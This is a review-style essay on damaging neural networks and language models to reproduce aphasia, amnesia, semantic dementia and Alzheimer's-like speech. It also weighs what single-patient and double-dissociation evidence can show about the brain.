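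Tasks in the same domain also share features other than the kind of thinking they require. The arithmetic tasks all end in a number, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template. Han and colleagues scored units only at the last token before the answer, where some units may simply promote a type of answer. They checked that similar wording could not explain all the overlap. They also found that GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks, separates language from the rest but doesn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. These checks make the result more convincing, although neither directly tests the effect of answer format.

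Han and colleagues' results may be compatible with those of Hanna and colleagues, who included far more of the model in their circuits for individual units. When Han and colleagues expanded their selection from the top 0.05 per cent of units to the top 5 per cent, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between domains fell from 5.4 to 1.4. It may be that the most important units for a task are fairly specialised and the many less important ones are used in all kinds of tasks.

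Han and colleagues also define language more narrowly than the localizer studies do. Six of their eight language tasks test grammatical agreement or similar rules, and the original and alternative versions differ by as little as a plural ending. A model without the units that track these differences can still understand a maths problem written in English. The localizer studies select units by contrasting sentences with nonwords, which covers everything that distinguishes language from gibberish, and a model without those units can't understand the problem at all. Patients with aphasia who can still calculate have often lost much more than agreement, so neither lesion yet reproduces their combination of severe language loss and intact reasoning.

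## Networks damaged to reproduce amnesia and dementia

Most of the researchers so far damaged networks to impair language. Memory disorders require a different test because patients retain much of their memory. A damaged network that resembles H.M. should fail to form new memories but keep its old knowledge. One that resembles a patient with semantic dementia should lose word meanings but still remember recent events.

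### How people recall a list

In a free recall experiment, people see a list of words one at a time and then say as many as they can, in any order. They tend to recall neighbours together. Someone who has just said the eighth word is likely to say the ninth next, and the seventh is also more likely than a word from farther away. Psychologists call this temporal contiguity and measure it with the conditional response probability, or CRP:

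CRP(lag) = jumps of that size made / jumps of that size possible

The lag is the distance between the two words in the original list, so a jump from the eighth word to the ninth has a lag of +1 and a jump to the seventh has a lag of −1.

The context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), an influential mathematical model of free recall, explains contiguity with a mental context that changes slowly as the list goes by:

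c_i = ρ × c_(i−1) + β × x_i

Here c_i is the context after word i, and x_i is what that word already brings to mind. β sets how far each word shifts the context, and ρ keeps the context's overall size constant. The model links each word to the context just before the word appeared.

Suppose a list contains "dog", "lamp" and "river", in that order. When the model recalls "lamp", it adds to its current context both the ordinary meaning of "lamp" and the old context in which it studied the word. The meaning favours "river", because "lamp" was part of the context when "river" appeared but not when "dog" did. The old context resembles those of both neighbours, so it can lead back to "dog" or on to "river". A version of the model that cannot restore old contexts should therefore lose most of its backward jumps.

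*Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory* (Salvatore and Zhang, 2025) compares its network with data from Daniela Palombo and colleagues, in which people with amnesia show roughly this pattern. Palombo's group tested ten people with damage to the medial temporal lobe and 16 healthy controls. The patients recalled fewer words and were much less likely to jump back one place in the list, but they still remembered the end of the list well.

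### A network that learns to recall without attention

Salvatore and Zhang used a type of network that engineers developed for translation, before transformers. An encoder reads the list one word at a time and keeps updating a "hidden state" of 32, 64 or 128 numbers. A decoder starts from the final hidden state and produces the recalled words. At each step, an attention mechanism compares the decoder's current state with every saved encoder state and returns a weighted average of them:

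weight of word i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_L))

L is the length of the list, and s_i is the similarity between the decoder's current state and the encoder's state at word i. Salvatore and Zhang show that this average has the same form as the context CMR would restore, averaged over many recalls. They therefore treat attention as the network's counterpart of the ability amnesic patients have lost, and the size of the hidden state as its working memory.

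The researchers trained versions of the network with and without attention to recall lists of 14 words. Each version gained a point for each correct word and lost a point for each wrong one and half a point for each repetition. With a hidden state of 64 numbers, the version without attention recalled fewer words and did not favour backward jumps at any stage of training. It recalled hardly anything with 32 numbers, but with 128 it did as well as the version with attention.

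The best strategy in this task is to start with the first word and work forwards, and attention lets the network get back to the beginning of the list to do this. Without attention, the network has to carry the first word in its hidden state while it reads the other 13, which takes a large hidden state. Salvatore and Zhang connect this with evidence that medial temporal damage impairs recall only when the material exceeds working memory. They removed attention because they already believed it played the role of the hippocampus, so the deficit itself is less interesting than its dependence on the size of the hidden state.

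Salvatore and Zhang trained the second network without attention from the start, although they call this an ablation. That is closer to a person who grows up without a working hippocampus than to H.M., who lost his as an adult. The large network may have recalled the list without attention only because it could develop another strategy during training. Removing attention from a network that had already been trained with it would test this.

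The evidence on backward jumps is also less direct than the comparison suggests. Once fully trained, the network with attention works strictly forwards too. It made backward jumps like those of healthy people only early in training, so Salvatore and Zhang are comparing the difference between patients and controls with results from partly trained networks. Both versions also seem to have kept a table of every word on the list and the encoder's state when it read that word, so the "amnesic" network lost one way of searching its memory but kept a perfect record of the list.

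### Attention heads that find what came next

Transformers don't carry a hidden state from word to word, but many contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. If a text contains "light cat table" and "cat" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that "table" comes next.

In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), Li, Benna and colleagues pointed out that one form of this mechanism follows the same steps as CMR. An earlier head finds where the current word occurred before and passes that position to the induction head, which uses it to find the word that followed. In CMR, a recalled word restores its old context, which leads to the next word. They also fitted CMR's equations to individual heads' attention to words at different lags. For the 20 strongest induction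 heads across 12 models, the average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters.

Li and colleagues then ablated the 10 per cent of heads that fitted CMR best. Most of the models became worse at using earlier text to predict later text, and ablating random heads did less harm. The researchers caution that some other property of the best-fitting heads could be responsible, and that the remaining heads may have made up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair.

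Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues tested recall more directly in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, April 2026). They gave each model 500 common words in random order, repeated one from the middle, and recorded the probability that each of the other words would come next. They averaged over 5,000 shuffles so that related pairs such as "blue" and "sky" would not affect the results.

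People's recall falls off gradually on both sides of a remembered word. In most of the models, only the next word was clearly more probable than the others, and in Llama hardly any word was. The resemblance to human memory that Li and colleagues found in the attention of single heads therefore doesn't extend to the output of whole models. This makes sense because the models are trained to predict the next word and seldom need to produce the previous one. Ablating 100 induction heads in the instruction-tuned Mistral model cut the probability of the next word from about 4 per cent to 1.4 per cent, while ablating 100 random heads raised it to nearly 7 per cent.

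In a second experiment, Bajaj and colleagues showed the models lists of 14 letters, with each list followed by a copy, and had them copy a final list. They scored the models by the CRP at a lag of +1, the probability that the model follows a letter with the one that came next in the list. Only Llama and Qwen learnt the task.

| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
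|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Llama, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Removing 50 induction heads, about 5 per cent of all heads in Llama, clearly harmed recall more than removing 50 random heads in all four models. The difference was less consistent when more or fewer heads were removed. Removing 100 random heads also ruined recall in three of the models, and the base Llama model did slightly worse after losing 25 random heads (0.46) than after losing 25 induction heads (0.54).

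The random control is also weaker than it sounds. Bajaj and colleagues drew the random heads only from those outside the top 300 for induction, so they compared the most induction-like heads with some of the least. They don't report matching the two groups by layer either. Testing heads with middling induction scores from the same layers as the top heads would show whether the damage rises steadily with the score.

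An earlier experiment by the same group is closer to a test of episodic memory, the memory for particular events. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) hid five short "episodes" in a long string of random tokens. Each episode consisted of a unique cue, a token that all five shared, and a unique target. The researchers then gave the model one cue and the shared token again at the end of the string, and it had to produce the matching target. Intact transformers usually gave the correct target the highest probability. After the researchers ablated induction heads, the probability often spread across the targets of the other episodes, as if the model had confused the episodes. Ablating 50 or 100 random heads sometimes disturbed the results too.

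The same study included state-space models, which in their basic form have no attention heads. Removing the 5 to 10 per cent of channels that contributed most to recall impaired these models in a similar way. So recall doesn't require attention, which weakens any argument that attention heads in particular correspond to the hippocampus.

### Is a model that cannot copy a list amnesic?

A patient trying to recall a list no longer has it in front of them, whereas a transformer's heads can still attend to every earlier token, however long ago it appeared. Removing induction heads is therefore more like making someone unable to copy from a page in front of them than like taking the page away.

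The ablated models also fail differently from amnesic patients, because they can't immediately repeat a list, while amnesic patients can if it is short. In this respect the models look more like the left-hemisphere patients with very short digit spans. Even this comparison is loose, since few healthy people could repeat 14 letters after one hearing. Lists of three or four letters would be more informative, because amnesic patients can repeat those.

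The damaged model's weights still hold what it learnt in training, much as H.M. kept his older knowledge. An undamaged model, though, already shows the broad pattern of amnesia. It can follow a conversation and draw on old knowledge, but its weights do not change in ordinary use, so it carries nothing over to the next conversation unless someone connects it to an outside store of notes or documents.

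In *From Observation to Intervention*, Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between knowledge in the weights, information in the current text, and records in an external store. They write that language models have no memory of events they have lived through, and that a component does not qualify as an artificial hippocampus just because it takes part in retrieval. In their view, the useful thing to carry over to brain research is the design of the experiments, such as checking whether changing one memory disturbs related ones.

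A fairer test of the analogy would ask the ablated model about facts from its training and facts stated earlier in the same text. If the damage resembles amnesia, the model should recall facts from training and facts stated a sentence ago, but not facts stated several pages ago. If it failed equally at both distances, the lesion would have damaged copying in general rather than caused something like amnesia.

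### Semantic dementia and the order of loss

People with semantic dementia lose knowledge of details first, so they call a zebra a horse before they call it just an animal. Later they also confuse things from different categories. They tend to treat every member of a category as its most typical member, and in one study a patient drew a duck with four legs.

By 2004, Timothy Rogers, James McClelland and colleagues had reproduced the order of loss in a neural network just by damaging it. The network's output had thresholds, which can hide a partial loss because a feature with strong support still counts as present after losing much of it. If general features start with more support than specific ones, they will survive longer.

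Jarvis, Klar and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, removed the thresholds and found that damage was no longer enough. They trained a linear network, one that only adds up weighted inputs, to list the features of objects arranged in a hierarchy. Its output was a level of confidence in each feature. Then they deleted hidden neurons a few at a time until none remained. In one version they retrained the network after every deletion, to imitate a patient who goes on seeing and naming things as the disease advances. (Wang and colleagues, by contrast, retrained the undamaged experts of OLMoE after a single injury.)

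An invented example shows why retraining matters. Eight animals all have the general feature "moves", and only the zebra has the specific feature "has stripes". The network starts with a confidence of 1 that the zebra has each feature. If its knowledge is spread evenly over the hidden neurons, deleting half of them halves both confidences, so neither feature is lost before the other.

Retraining restores "moves" more than "has stripes", because examples of all eight animals raise the network's confidence in "moves", while only examples of the zebra raise it for "has stripes". Suppose a period of retraining closes 80 per cent of the gap for "moves" and 10 per cent for "has stripes". The table shows the network's confidence if half of the remaining neurons die in each round of damage.

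| Neurons left | Both features, no retraining | "Moves", with retraining | "Has stripes", with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 1/8 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.26 |

A shortage of hidden neurons is a second reason for the same order. A linear network needs at least one hidden neuron for each independent distinction it draws. When only a few are left, retraining uses them for the distinctions that reduce the total error most, which are usually the general ones.

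Jarvis and colleagues measured errors as a percentage of the errors a naive network made. They tested the linear network and another that had a threshold on its hidden neurons but not on its outputs.

| Hidden layer | Retraining after each deletion | Error on the most general features | Error on the most specific features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 58.3% | 79.9% |
| Linear | 200 rounds | 0.0% | 62.5% |
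| With thresholds | None | 51.5% | 84.5% |
| With thresholds | 200 rounds | 2.8% | 62.5% |

When the researchers showed the network some objects twice as often during retraining, it began to give rarer objects the features of the common ones, as the patient did when drawing the duck. Retraining can therefore explain both the order of loss and the pull towards typical examples.

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that relearning, rather than the loss of neurons itself, causes the pattern, but the table supports only the weaker claim that relearning strengthens it. Even without retraining, error rates were higher on specific features than on general ones, by 22 points in one network and 33 in the other. Retraining made this difference much larger, mainly by reducing errors on general features. Since the network built by Rogers and colleagues showed the pattern without retraining, relearning is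 necessary only if the brain's output is more like a graded level of confidence than a yes-or-no decision. Jarvis and colleagues argue that tasks such as drawing or choosing between pictures do call for graded output, which is reasonable but hard to check.

Evidence from patients is also thin. Jarvis and colleagues note that researchers have documented relearning after sudden injuries such as stroke, but have little evidence of it in slow diseases like this one. The network received the full list of correct features 200 times after every deletion, while a patient comes across zebras only occasionally and seldom hears all the facts about them. If the relearning account is right, patients who decline quickly, or who have little contact with the things they are forgetting, should lose general and specific knowledge at more similar rates, which thresholds alone would not obviously predict.

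### No semantic dementia in a large language model yet

There appears to be no published attempt to produce semantic dementia by damaging a large language model. Two papers come closest. *A semantic dementia-based testbed* (2021) describes two lesioned networks, neither of them a large language model. One was trained to sort things into categories and the other was trained on their meanings, and both had to match words to pictures, as patients do in the clinic. *HASS* (2026) uses a large language model, Google's Gemini 3, to write text in the style of a related disorder, logopenic progressive aphasia, in which people struggle to find words. But the model is undamaged and follows written instructions, which penalise any features of the semantic variant.

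This is a surprising gap, because a language model suits the disorder well. Its symptoms concern the meanings of words, and they show up better in a transcript than the strained speech of Broca's aphasia. Researchers could remove units in small steps and ask the model after each step whether a zebra is an animal, whether it has hooves and whether it has stripes. They would also need to check that grammar and recall of the current text survive. Running the experiment with and without retraining between steps would test the relearning account in a network that was not designed to fit it.

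### Degraded models and the speech of people with Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease has attracted more attention than semantic dementia, largely because doctors would like a cheap way to detect it from speech. Patients use more common words, repeat themselves and say "she" where a healthy person might say "the mother". Researchers measure how unexpected a text is to a language model with perplexity:

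perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity on that text is 20. In *A Tale of Two Perplexities* (2020), Trevor Cohen and Serguei Pakhomov trained one small model on patients' speech and another on healthy people's, then compared the two models' perplexities. This method needs transcripts from many patients, and few such transcripts exist.

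Li, Knopman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-D*, replaced the patient-trained model with a damaged one. They took the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and set half of the value matrix to zero in some of the layers. They then calculated

ratio = perplexity of GPT-2 / perplexity of the damaged copy

Suppose a healthy person's description of a picture has a perplexity of 30 for GPT-2 and 60 for the damaged copy, a ratio of 0.5. A patient's vaguer description might have perplexities of 50 and 62.5, a ratio of 0.8. The damage raises perplexity less for the second description because it has less specific content to help the intact model predict the words. A high ratio therefore points to dementia.

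Li and colleagues tried damaging all 4,096 possible sets of the model's 12 layers. They chose the best set using part of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times. Testing on separate data guards against the lucky results that can come from keeping the best of 200,000 runs for each patient. In the table, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient has a higher ratio than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is chance.

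| Transcripts | People with dementia | Healthy people | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture descriptions, matched for age and sex | 78 | 78 | 0.80 | 71% |
| Picture descriptions, larger set | 169 | 99 | 0.81 | 76% |
| Conversations | 234 | 48 | 0.77 | 71% |

The ratio also rose as scores on a standard 30-point test of mental function fell, with correlations of about −0.5. Li and colleagues report that their method transfers from picture descriptions to conversations better than classifiers trained directly on transcripts, and that the text the damaged model generates has features of Alzheimer's speech. They looked for greater use of common words and more repetition.

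Those features are weak evidence of a resemblance to the disease. A model that has lost information about the context tends to use words that are common in any context, whatever caused the loss, and damaged models of all kinds repeat themselves. Li and colleagues did apply the same repetition penalty to both models, so the decoding method alone shouldn't explain a difference between them.

A later result suggests that the damaged model responds to simple language in general. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Dementia* (Peled-Cohen and Reichart, 2024) describes a follow-up that applied a degraded model to children's speech. The degraded model had lower perplexity than intact GPT-2 on picture descriptions by dementia patients and young children, but higher perplexity on descriptions by children over eight. Its lower perplexity is therefore not specific to dementia. This may not matter for screening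 adults, but it matters a great deal for using the damage to learn about the disease. An intact model much smaller than GPT-2 would be a good control. If it worked as well as the damaged model, the damage would have no special connection with dementia.

Peled-Cohen and Reichart reviewed 242 papers on language technology for dementia and list degraded models among the little-explored research directions. They suggest imitating the protein deposits of Alzheimer's disease on a model's neurons. But nobody knows what a deposit would correspond to in a transformer, so researchers would have to decide how it affects a neuron, and the results would depend on that decision.

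In *Neural Erosion*, Alexos, Tsai and colleagues (2024) imitated progressive decline more crudely. They removed increasing numbers of LLaMA 2's connections or neurons, or added increasing amounts of noise, and gave the model IQ tests. It lost abstract reasoning first, then mathematics and finally language, as would be expected if harder tasks simply failed sooner. This order doesn't match the typical course of Alzheimer's disease, in which memory for recent events usually goes early, and it is nearly the reverse of the order in semantic dementia.

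In *Too Big to Fail*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2024) ablated attention heads in GPT-2 models of different sizes. The larger models had to lose a disproportionately larger share of their heads to deteriorate as much as the smaller ones. The researchers, several of whom had worked on GPT-D, compare this to cognitive and brain reserve, the idea that people with more neurons or more efficient processing can withstand more disease before they show symptoms.

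Similarly, Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after damaging any one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Spare capacity could plausibly explain both results, and it is part of what neurologists mean by reserve. But researchers often estimate people's reserve from their education or occupation, which may change how a brain works without making it larger. A closer parallel would compare models of the same size that had received different training.

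## What a damaged model can show about the brain

A damaged model making the same mistakes as a patient is not enough to show that the patient's brain works like the model. Several weaker claims lie between that observation and that conclusion, and each needs its own evidence.

### A ladder of claims

If a damaged model sometimes produces "dog" for "cat", as a patient might, this shows very little about the brain, because almost any system that chooses between words will sometimes make this error when damaged. Matching the proportions of a patient's errors is stronger evidence, although a search through enough lesions can find such a match by luck. It is harder to get the model to fail on the same items as the patient by luck, but an unfamiliar object could be difficult for both for unrelated reasons.

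If damaging different parts of the model causes different deficits, task difficulty alone cannot explain them. If the model also predicts the errors or recovery of patients whose data were not used to fit it, flexible fitting cannot explain its success. The strongest claim is that the brain and the model produce the error by the same mechanism. Matching behaviour is not enough to establish this claim, which also requires evidence about what happens inside both.

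The table places the main studies on this ladder.

| Claim | Some support | Weak or negative result |
|---|---|---|
| The error can occur | Hinton and Shallice; Wang and colleagues; the CLAMP search; Salvatore and Zhang; Roll and colleagues | Bajaj and colleagues (unlike amnesia) |
| Its proportions match | Yang and colleagues' study of error profiles; Fridriksson and colleagues | Roll and colleagues; Plaut and Shallice (too few wrong words) |
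| The same items are hard | Yang and colleagues (six of eight categories); Honarmand and colleagues (sound items) | Honarmand and colleagues (letter-order items) |
| Separate damage gives separate deficits | Plaut and Shallice; Han and colleagues (no patients) | Dager and colleagues; Jamaa and colleagues; the CLAMP search |
| New patients or treatments are predicted | *GPT-D* (diagnosis only) | Yang and colleagues (recovery) |
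| The mechanism is shared | None | None |

A study can support a claim in an earlier row without supporting the later ones. Han and colleagues found separate deficits in language models but did not compare them with patients. In the small-network studies, researchers assumed a mechanism and then checked whether it produced the right errors, so that work cannot count as evidence for the last row either.

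### What single patients can show

Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about what separate deficits reveal. Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, defended the study of single patients and set out what must be true for their errors to show how a healthy mind works. There are four assumptions:

- Fractionation: damage can impair some parts of the mind and spare others.
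- Modularity: the mind consists of partly independent components.
- Transparency: a damaged mind is the old one with something missing, not a new arrangement.
- Universality: all healthy people have the same components.

About thirty years later, Coltheart concluded in *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology* that all four were still defensible. Others disagree, particularly about transparency. In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, Farah criticises the closely related assumption that the undamaged parts keep working as they did before the damage.

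Networks meet the transparency assumption in one respect, because the surviving weights do not change. But the surviving parts receive altered input and may partly compensate for the loss. Some methods of damage also break the assumption outright. *Double Dissociation*, by the philosopher Davies, quotes Coltheart's version of it, which is that damage can "subtract from the system, but cannot add to it". Noise strong enough to reverse the signs of many weights does add to the system, because the damaged layer sends signals that the intact model would never have produced. This may be one reason LLaVA invents so many more words than patients do.

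Universality automatically holds within one model, because every lesion starts from the same weights. It may not hold between models. Damage to Hinton and Shallice's network selectively spared food words, but this did not happen in a second copy of the network. Lesioning one model thousands of times is therefore more like damaging one person's brain in thousands of ways than like testing thousands of patients.

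Caramazza also objected to averaging patients' results. Two patients with the same diagnosis may have different underlying damage, and unless the damage is identical in every relevant respect, "the grouping of patients' performance results in meaningless entities". By this standard, Yang and colleagues' comparison of difficult pictures is doubtful, because they averaged results from 88 people with several types of aphasia and compared them with the model's average over every layer and noise level. They also looked for the setting that best reproduced each patient's pattern of correct answers. The average correlation was 0.355, far above what they got by chance. Matching each patient separately follows Caramazza's rule but again raises the problem of lucky matches.

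### The dispute over double dissociation

In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), Shallice defended the double dissociation but showed that it needs a careful definition. Davies describes the problem, which Shallice called a resource artefact. Suppose one system performs two tasks. Performance on task A stays high under moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on task B declines steadily. A patient with moderate damage might score 95 on A and 60 on B, and one with severe damage 10 on A and 20 on B. Each patient is better at a different task, although both have damage to the same system.

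Shallice's solution was to compare the patients with each other. In this example, the first patient is better than the second on both tasks. If instead the first patient were clearly better on one task and the second clearly better on the other, different amounts of damage to a single system could not explain the result, provided that more damage never improves performance. Davies calls this pattern a double dissociation with cross-over.

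Plaut and Shallice's network shows a cross-over between concrete and abstract words for some pairs of lesions, but for other pairs, one lesion is worse for both kinds of word. In Qwen2-VL, the reading lesion impaired reading more than a random lesion of the same size did, and impaired performance on visual puzzles less. If both differences are reliable, this is also a cross-over, and it is stronger evidence than the reading deficit alone.

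Shallice did not think that even a cross-over double dissociation proves there are separate modules. For example, one patient might see perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15, and another might show the reverse, yet it would be odd to say that the cells responsible for the two positions belong to different systems. He complained that other researchers had begun to treat explanations in terms of separate subsystems as "almost having the force of a logical inference".

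Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, went further and argued that a single process can mimic a double dissociation. They proposed looking for a "reversed association" instead. This requires performance on two tasks to change in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. The following invented scores show one:

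| Lesion | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90 | 80 |
| Moderate | 70 | 60 |
| Severe | 60 | 75 |

Both scores fall from the mild lesion to the moderate one, but then A falls while B rises. A single process cannot produce this pattern if performance on each task either always improves or always worsens as the process becomes more efficient. Unlike Shallice's rule, this rule still works if damage improves performance on one task. That matters for networks because Qwen2-VL got better at matching sentences to pictures after its reading lesion.

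Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, replied that a reversed association shows less than Dunn and Kirsner had claimed. It can rule out a single process, but it doesn't show that the two processes are independent. In their counterexample, performance on one task is the sum of two processes, the second of which depends entirely on the first:

performance = p − p²

As p rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, performance rises from 0.16 to 0.25 and then falls back to 0.16. If a second task depends only on p, its score rises throughout, so the two tasks show a reversed association even though only one quantity has changed. The parts of a transformer depend on each other similarly, since changing one layer changes the input to all later ones. Two processes in a transformer may therefore be distinct even if no lesion can affect one without affecting the other.

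Other critics built or described systems that would mislead a neuropsychologist. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports systematic lesions to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations typically don't reveal a system's modules. Ganis, in *Can double dissociation uncover the modularity of cognitive processes?*, shows that systems without modules can produce double dissociations. McClelland and Lupyan (2003), in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, argue similarly that in developmental disorders, different abnormalities in one network can cause contrasting deficits.

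Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* considers two tasks that share almost all their mechanisms. Damage to the small part unique to each task could still cause a double dissociation. Someone who concluded from this that the tasks use different mechanisms would be right only about those small parts.

Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone (2001) object that, in practice, researchers who believe in separate reading modules disagree about which patients are "pure" cases, so they keep looking for purer ones and dividing the modules further. Damaged models could make this habit worse. Real patients with unusual deficits are rare, but a researcher can keep generating lesions in a model until one produces a deficit that is pure enough.

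Davies replies that these critics are attacking a rule that neuropsychologists don't use. No scientific evidence logically entails the theory that explains it, and he points out that nobody writes papers dismissing reaction times for that reason. In his view, neuropsychologists infer the best available explanation, and a double dissociation supports separate modules if the alternatives explain it less well.

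His best example is the patient KF, who could hardly repeat two digits but formed new long-term memories normally. The leading theory of the 1960s held that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. When Shallice first heard about KF, he called the case "theoretically impossible". KF was important because that theory had ruled out such a patient, and refuting it did not require H.M.'s opposite pattern.

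A double dissociation doesn't reveal a system's parts by itself, as the critics say, but it can still help to choose between theories, as Davies argues. Damaged networks are useful in this dispute because they provide alternative explanations detailed enough to test. However, finding a network that produces a double dissociation without modules isn't enough to make modules unlikely in the brain, because their likelihood also depends on how well the network explains everything else known about the patients.

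The same caution applies to experiments on healthy people. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2018) used state-trace analysis to re-examine evidence that reasoning and category learning each involve two separate systems. Like the test for a reversed association, this method checks whether a single process could explain performance on two tasks. Under more realistic assumptions, much of the evidence no longer supported two systems.

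### Different causes of the same failure

Clinical tests classify responses by what the person says, not by what went wrong. Fridriksson and colleagues explain that patients who give no response are often still trying to name the picture but cannot find the word or its sounds. A damaged model may give no response because its probabilities have become nearly useless or because it fails to start writing at all, and the test counts both failures as the same error.

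This affects much of the apparent resemblance between LLaVA and patients, because on two thirds of the pictures the most common failure for both was giving no response. Fridriksson and colleagues deny that similar errors imply a shared mechanism. They describe their method as a way to find similarities in behaviour, which may have different causes.

When a damaged model gives no answer, it may have lost access to the word, or its whole output may have collapsed. Researchers can separate these causes by testing for an effect that only one of them should have. Many patients who cannot name a picture succeed when someone gives them the first sound. Similarly, if the model has lost access to the word, the first letters should help it more than equally informative letters from elsewhere in the word. If its whole output has collapsed, neither hint should help much.

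Mixed errors such as "rat" for "cat" allow another test. In Dell's model, feedback from sounds to words makes these errors more common. Yang and colleagues argue that LLaVA has no such feedback and should not show the increase. In the earlier study of error profiles, LLaVA and the patients made mixed errors at almost the same rate. If the increase appeared only in patients, those similar rates would come from different mechanisms.

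### Loose syndromes and shared arteries

A model cannot resemble Broca's aphasia more closely than patients with Broca's aphasia resemble one another. Roll and colleagues argue that the types of aphasia are not natural kinds, because they don't divide patients along real boundaries in how language works, so the researchers compare individual symptoms instead. Clinicians still find the types useful as summaries, and a model that resembled none of them would be informative. But a match to a type is weak evidence of which part of language has failed.

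Yeaton and colleagues classify errors instead of sorting people into types. They trace the simplified sentences common in Broca's aphasia to trouble putting words and endings in order. They trace garbled sentences to an earlier stage, when the speaker works out how the parts of a sentence relate. Some earlier researchers had attributed both problems to a single grammatical deficit. In the average participant, about 10 per cent of utterances had only ordering errors, 22 per cent had only structural errors, and 4.5 per cent had both, so a single label for each person would have hidden much of the variation.

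This approach depends on recognising the errors reliably, which is hard even for experts. Additional raters' codes exactly matched the original team's for 70 per cent of utterances (kappa 0.43). They disagreed most about whether a sentence contained a structural error or was grammatical. Anyone who applied the scheme to a damaged model would face the same difficulty, and would not know what the output was supposed to say.

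Syndromes also partly reflect the layout of the arteries. If one artery supplies the tissue for two unrelated abilities, strokes will often damage both. Clinicians will then see the two deficits together because of the blood supply, and the combination will not be evidence about language. A model has no arteries, and researchers usually damage one matrix or a random set of weights, so there is no reason to expect the same combinations in damaged models.

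It would help to compare models with people whose brain damage was not caused by a stroke. Tumours, surgery and degenerative diseases do not follow the arteries as strokes do. If two symptoms occur together after all of these, shared blood supply is an unlikely explanation, and it would be more interesting if the symptoms did not occur together in damaged models.

### The lack of speech and hearing

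Several distinctions between types of aphasia depend on abilities that a text model doesn't have. For example, people with conduction aphasia have difficulty repeating sentences. A person has to hear a sentence, hold it in mind and say it, while a text model only has to copy it, so the same task tests a different ability in the model.

Some comparisons are still possible. Text can provide evidence of how well a person or model chooses between related words, keeps track of who did what, and knows that zebras have stripes. Claims about these abilities are better supported than claims about whole syndromes, most of which also involve hearing and speaking.

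### Showing that a mechanism is enough

The safest use of a damaged model is to show that a mechanism can produce a pattern of impairment. Plaut and Shallice used damaged attractor networks to show that the mixture of errors in deep dyslexia doesn't require two injuries. They did not show that patients' brains contain such networks. A model doesn't have to be a realistic brain to refute a claim that something is impossible, because one counterexample is enough.

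The argument works if the researchers did not explicitly build the result into the network, the pattern survives reasonable changes to the network, and they can identify the mechanism responsible. The last condition is the hardest to meet with large language models. When damage to LLaVA reproduces a patient's errors, something among its 13 billion parameters is sufficient to produce them, but nobody can yet say what. A neuropsychologist learns much less from this than from a small network whose workings can be analyzed.

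Large models are better suited to showing what learning can produce. Han and colleagues found that models trained mostly to predict text use partly separate units for grammar and for several kinds of reasoning, although their designers didn't build in this division. Learning can therefore produce such a division, but the finding doesn't establish whether the brain's is inborn or learnt.

### Using a missing component as a test

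Yang and colleagues want to generalize their argument about LLaVA's missing sound stage into a method they call computational architectural dissociation. Researchers find a component that a model lacks, predict which human errors depend on it, and check whether those are the only errors the model fails to reproduce.

Two of the study's results support the argument. Formal errors were more common than semantic errors, at 6.3 and 2.7 per cent, but only semantic errors occurred on the same pictures in the model and the patients. A shortage of formal errors therefore doesn't easily explain why they showed no such correlation. Yang and colleagues also considered whether LLaVA might learn about sound through spelling, since English spelling is a fairly good guide to pronunciation. They report that similarity between the model's tokens is almost unrelated to similarity between the words' sounds.

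Even so, it isn't clear that the component is missing. Language models trained only on text can write rhyming verse, so they must learn something about how words sound, even if their tokens don't encode it. Fridriksson and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, suggested two possible reasons why LLaVA rarely makes sound errors. It may have no process for assembling sounds, or it may encode sounds more robustly than people do. Only the first supports the argument, and the study of difficult pictures doesn't directly rule out the second.

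The inference would work best with two models that are alike except for the component in question. Salvatore and Zhang came close to this design when they trained the same memory network with and without attention. For naming, the speech component that Yang and colleagues want to add to LLaVA would support the inference if it improved the match for formal errors and left the match for semantic errors about the same. If both matches improved, the component would probably have made the model better in general.

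The researchers also suggest using the method in other areas, such as comparing text-only models with speech-trained ones to test whether people have separate routes for reading by sight and by sound. A missing component can support a theory in this way only if researchers commit to their predictions before seeing the results. LLaVA's results in two ambiguous categories, nonwords and missing responses, would have fit the theory whichever way they came out.

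### Learning from a mismatch

Damaged language models do not show symptoms in the combinations seen in patients with aphasia. Roll and colleagues argue that if the symptoms followed from the structure of language itself, any damaged system that uses language should show them in similar combinations. They therefore attribute the human pattern to the way the brain happens to organise language.

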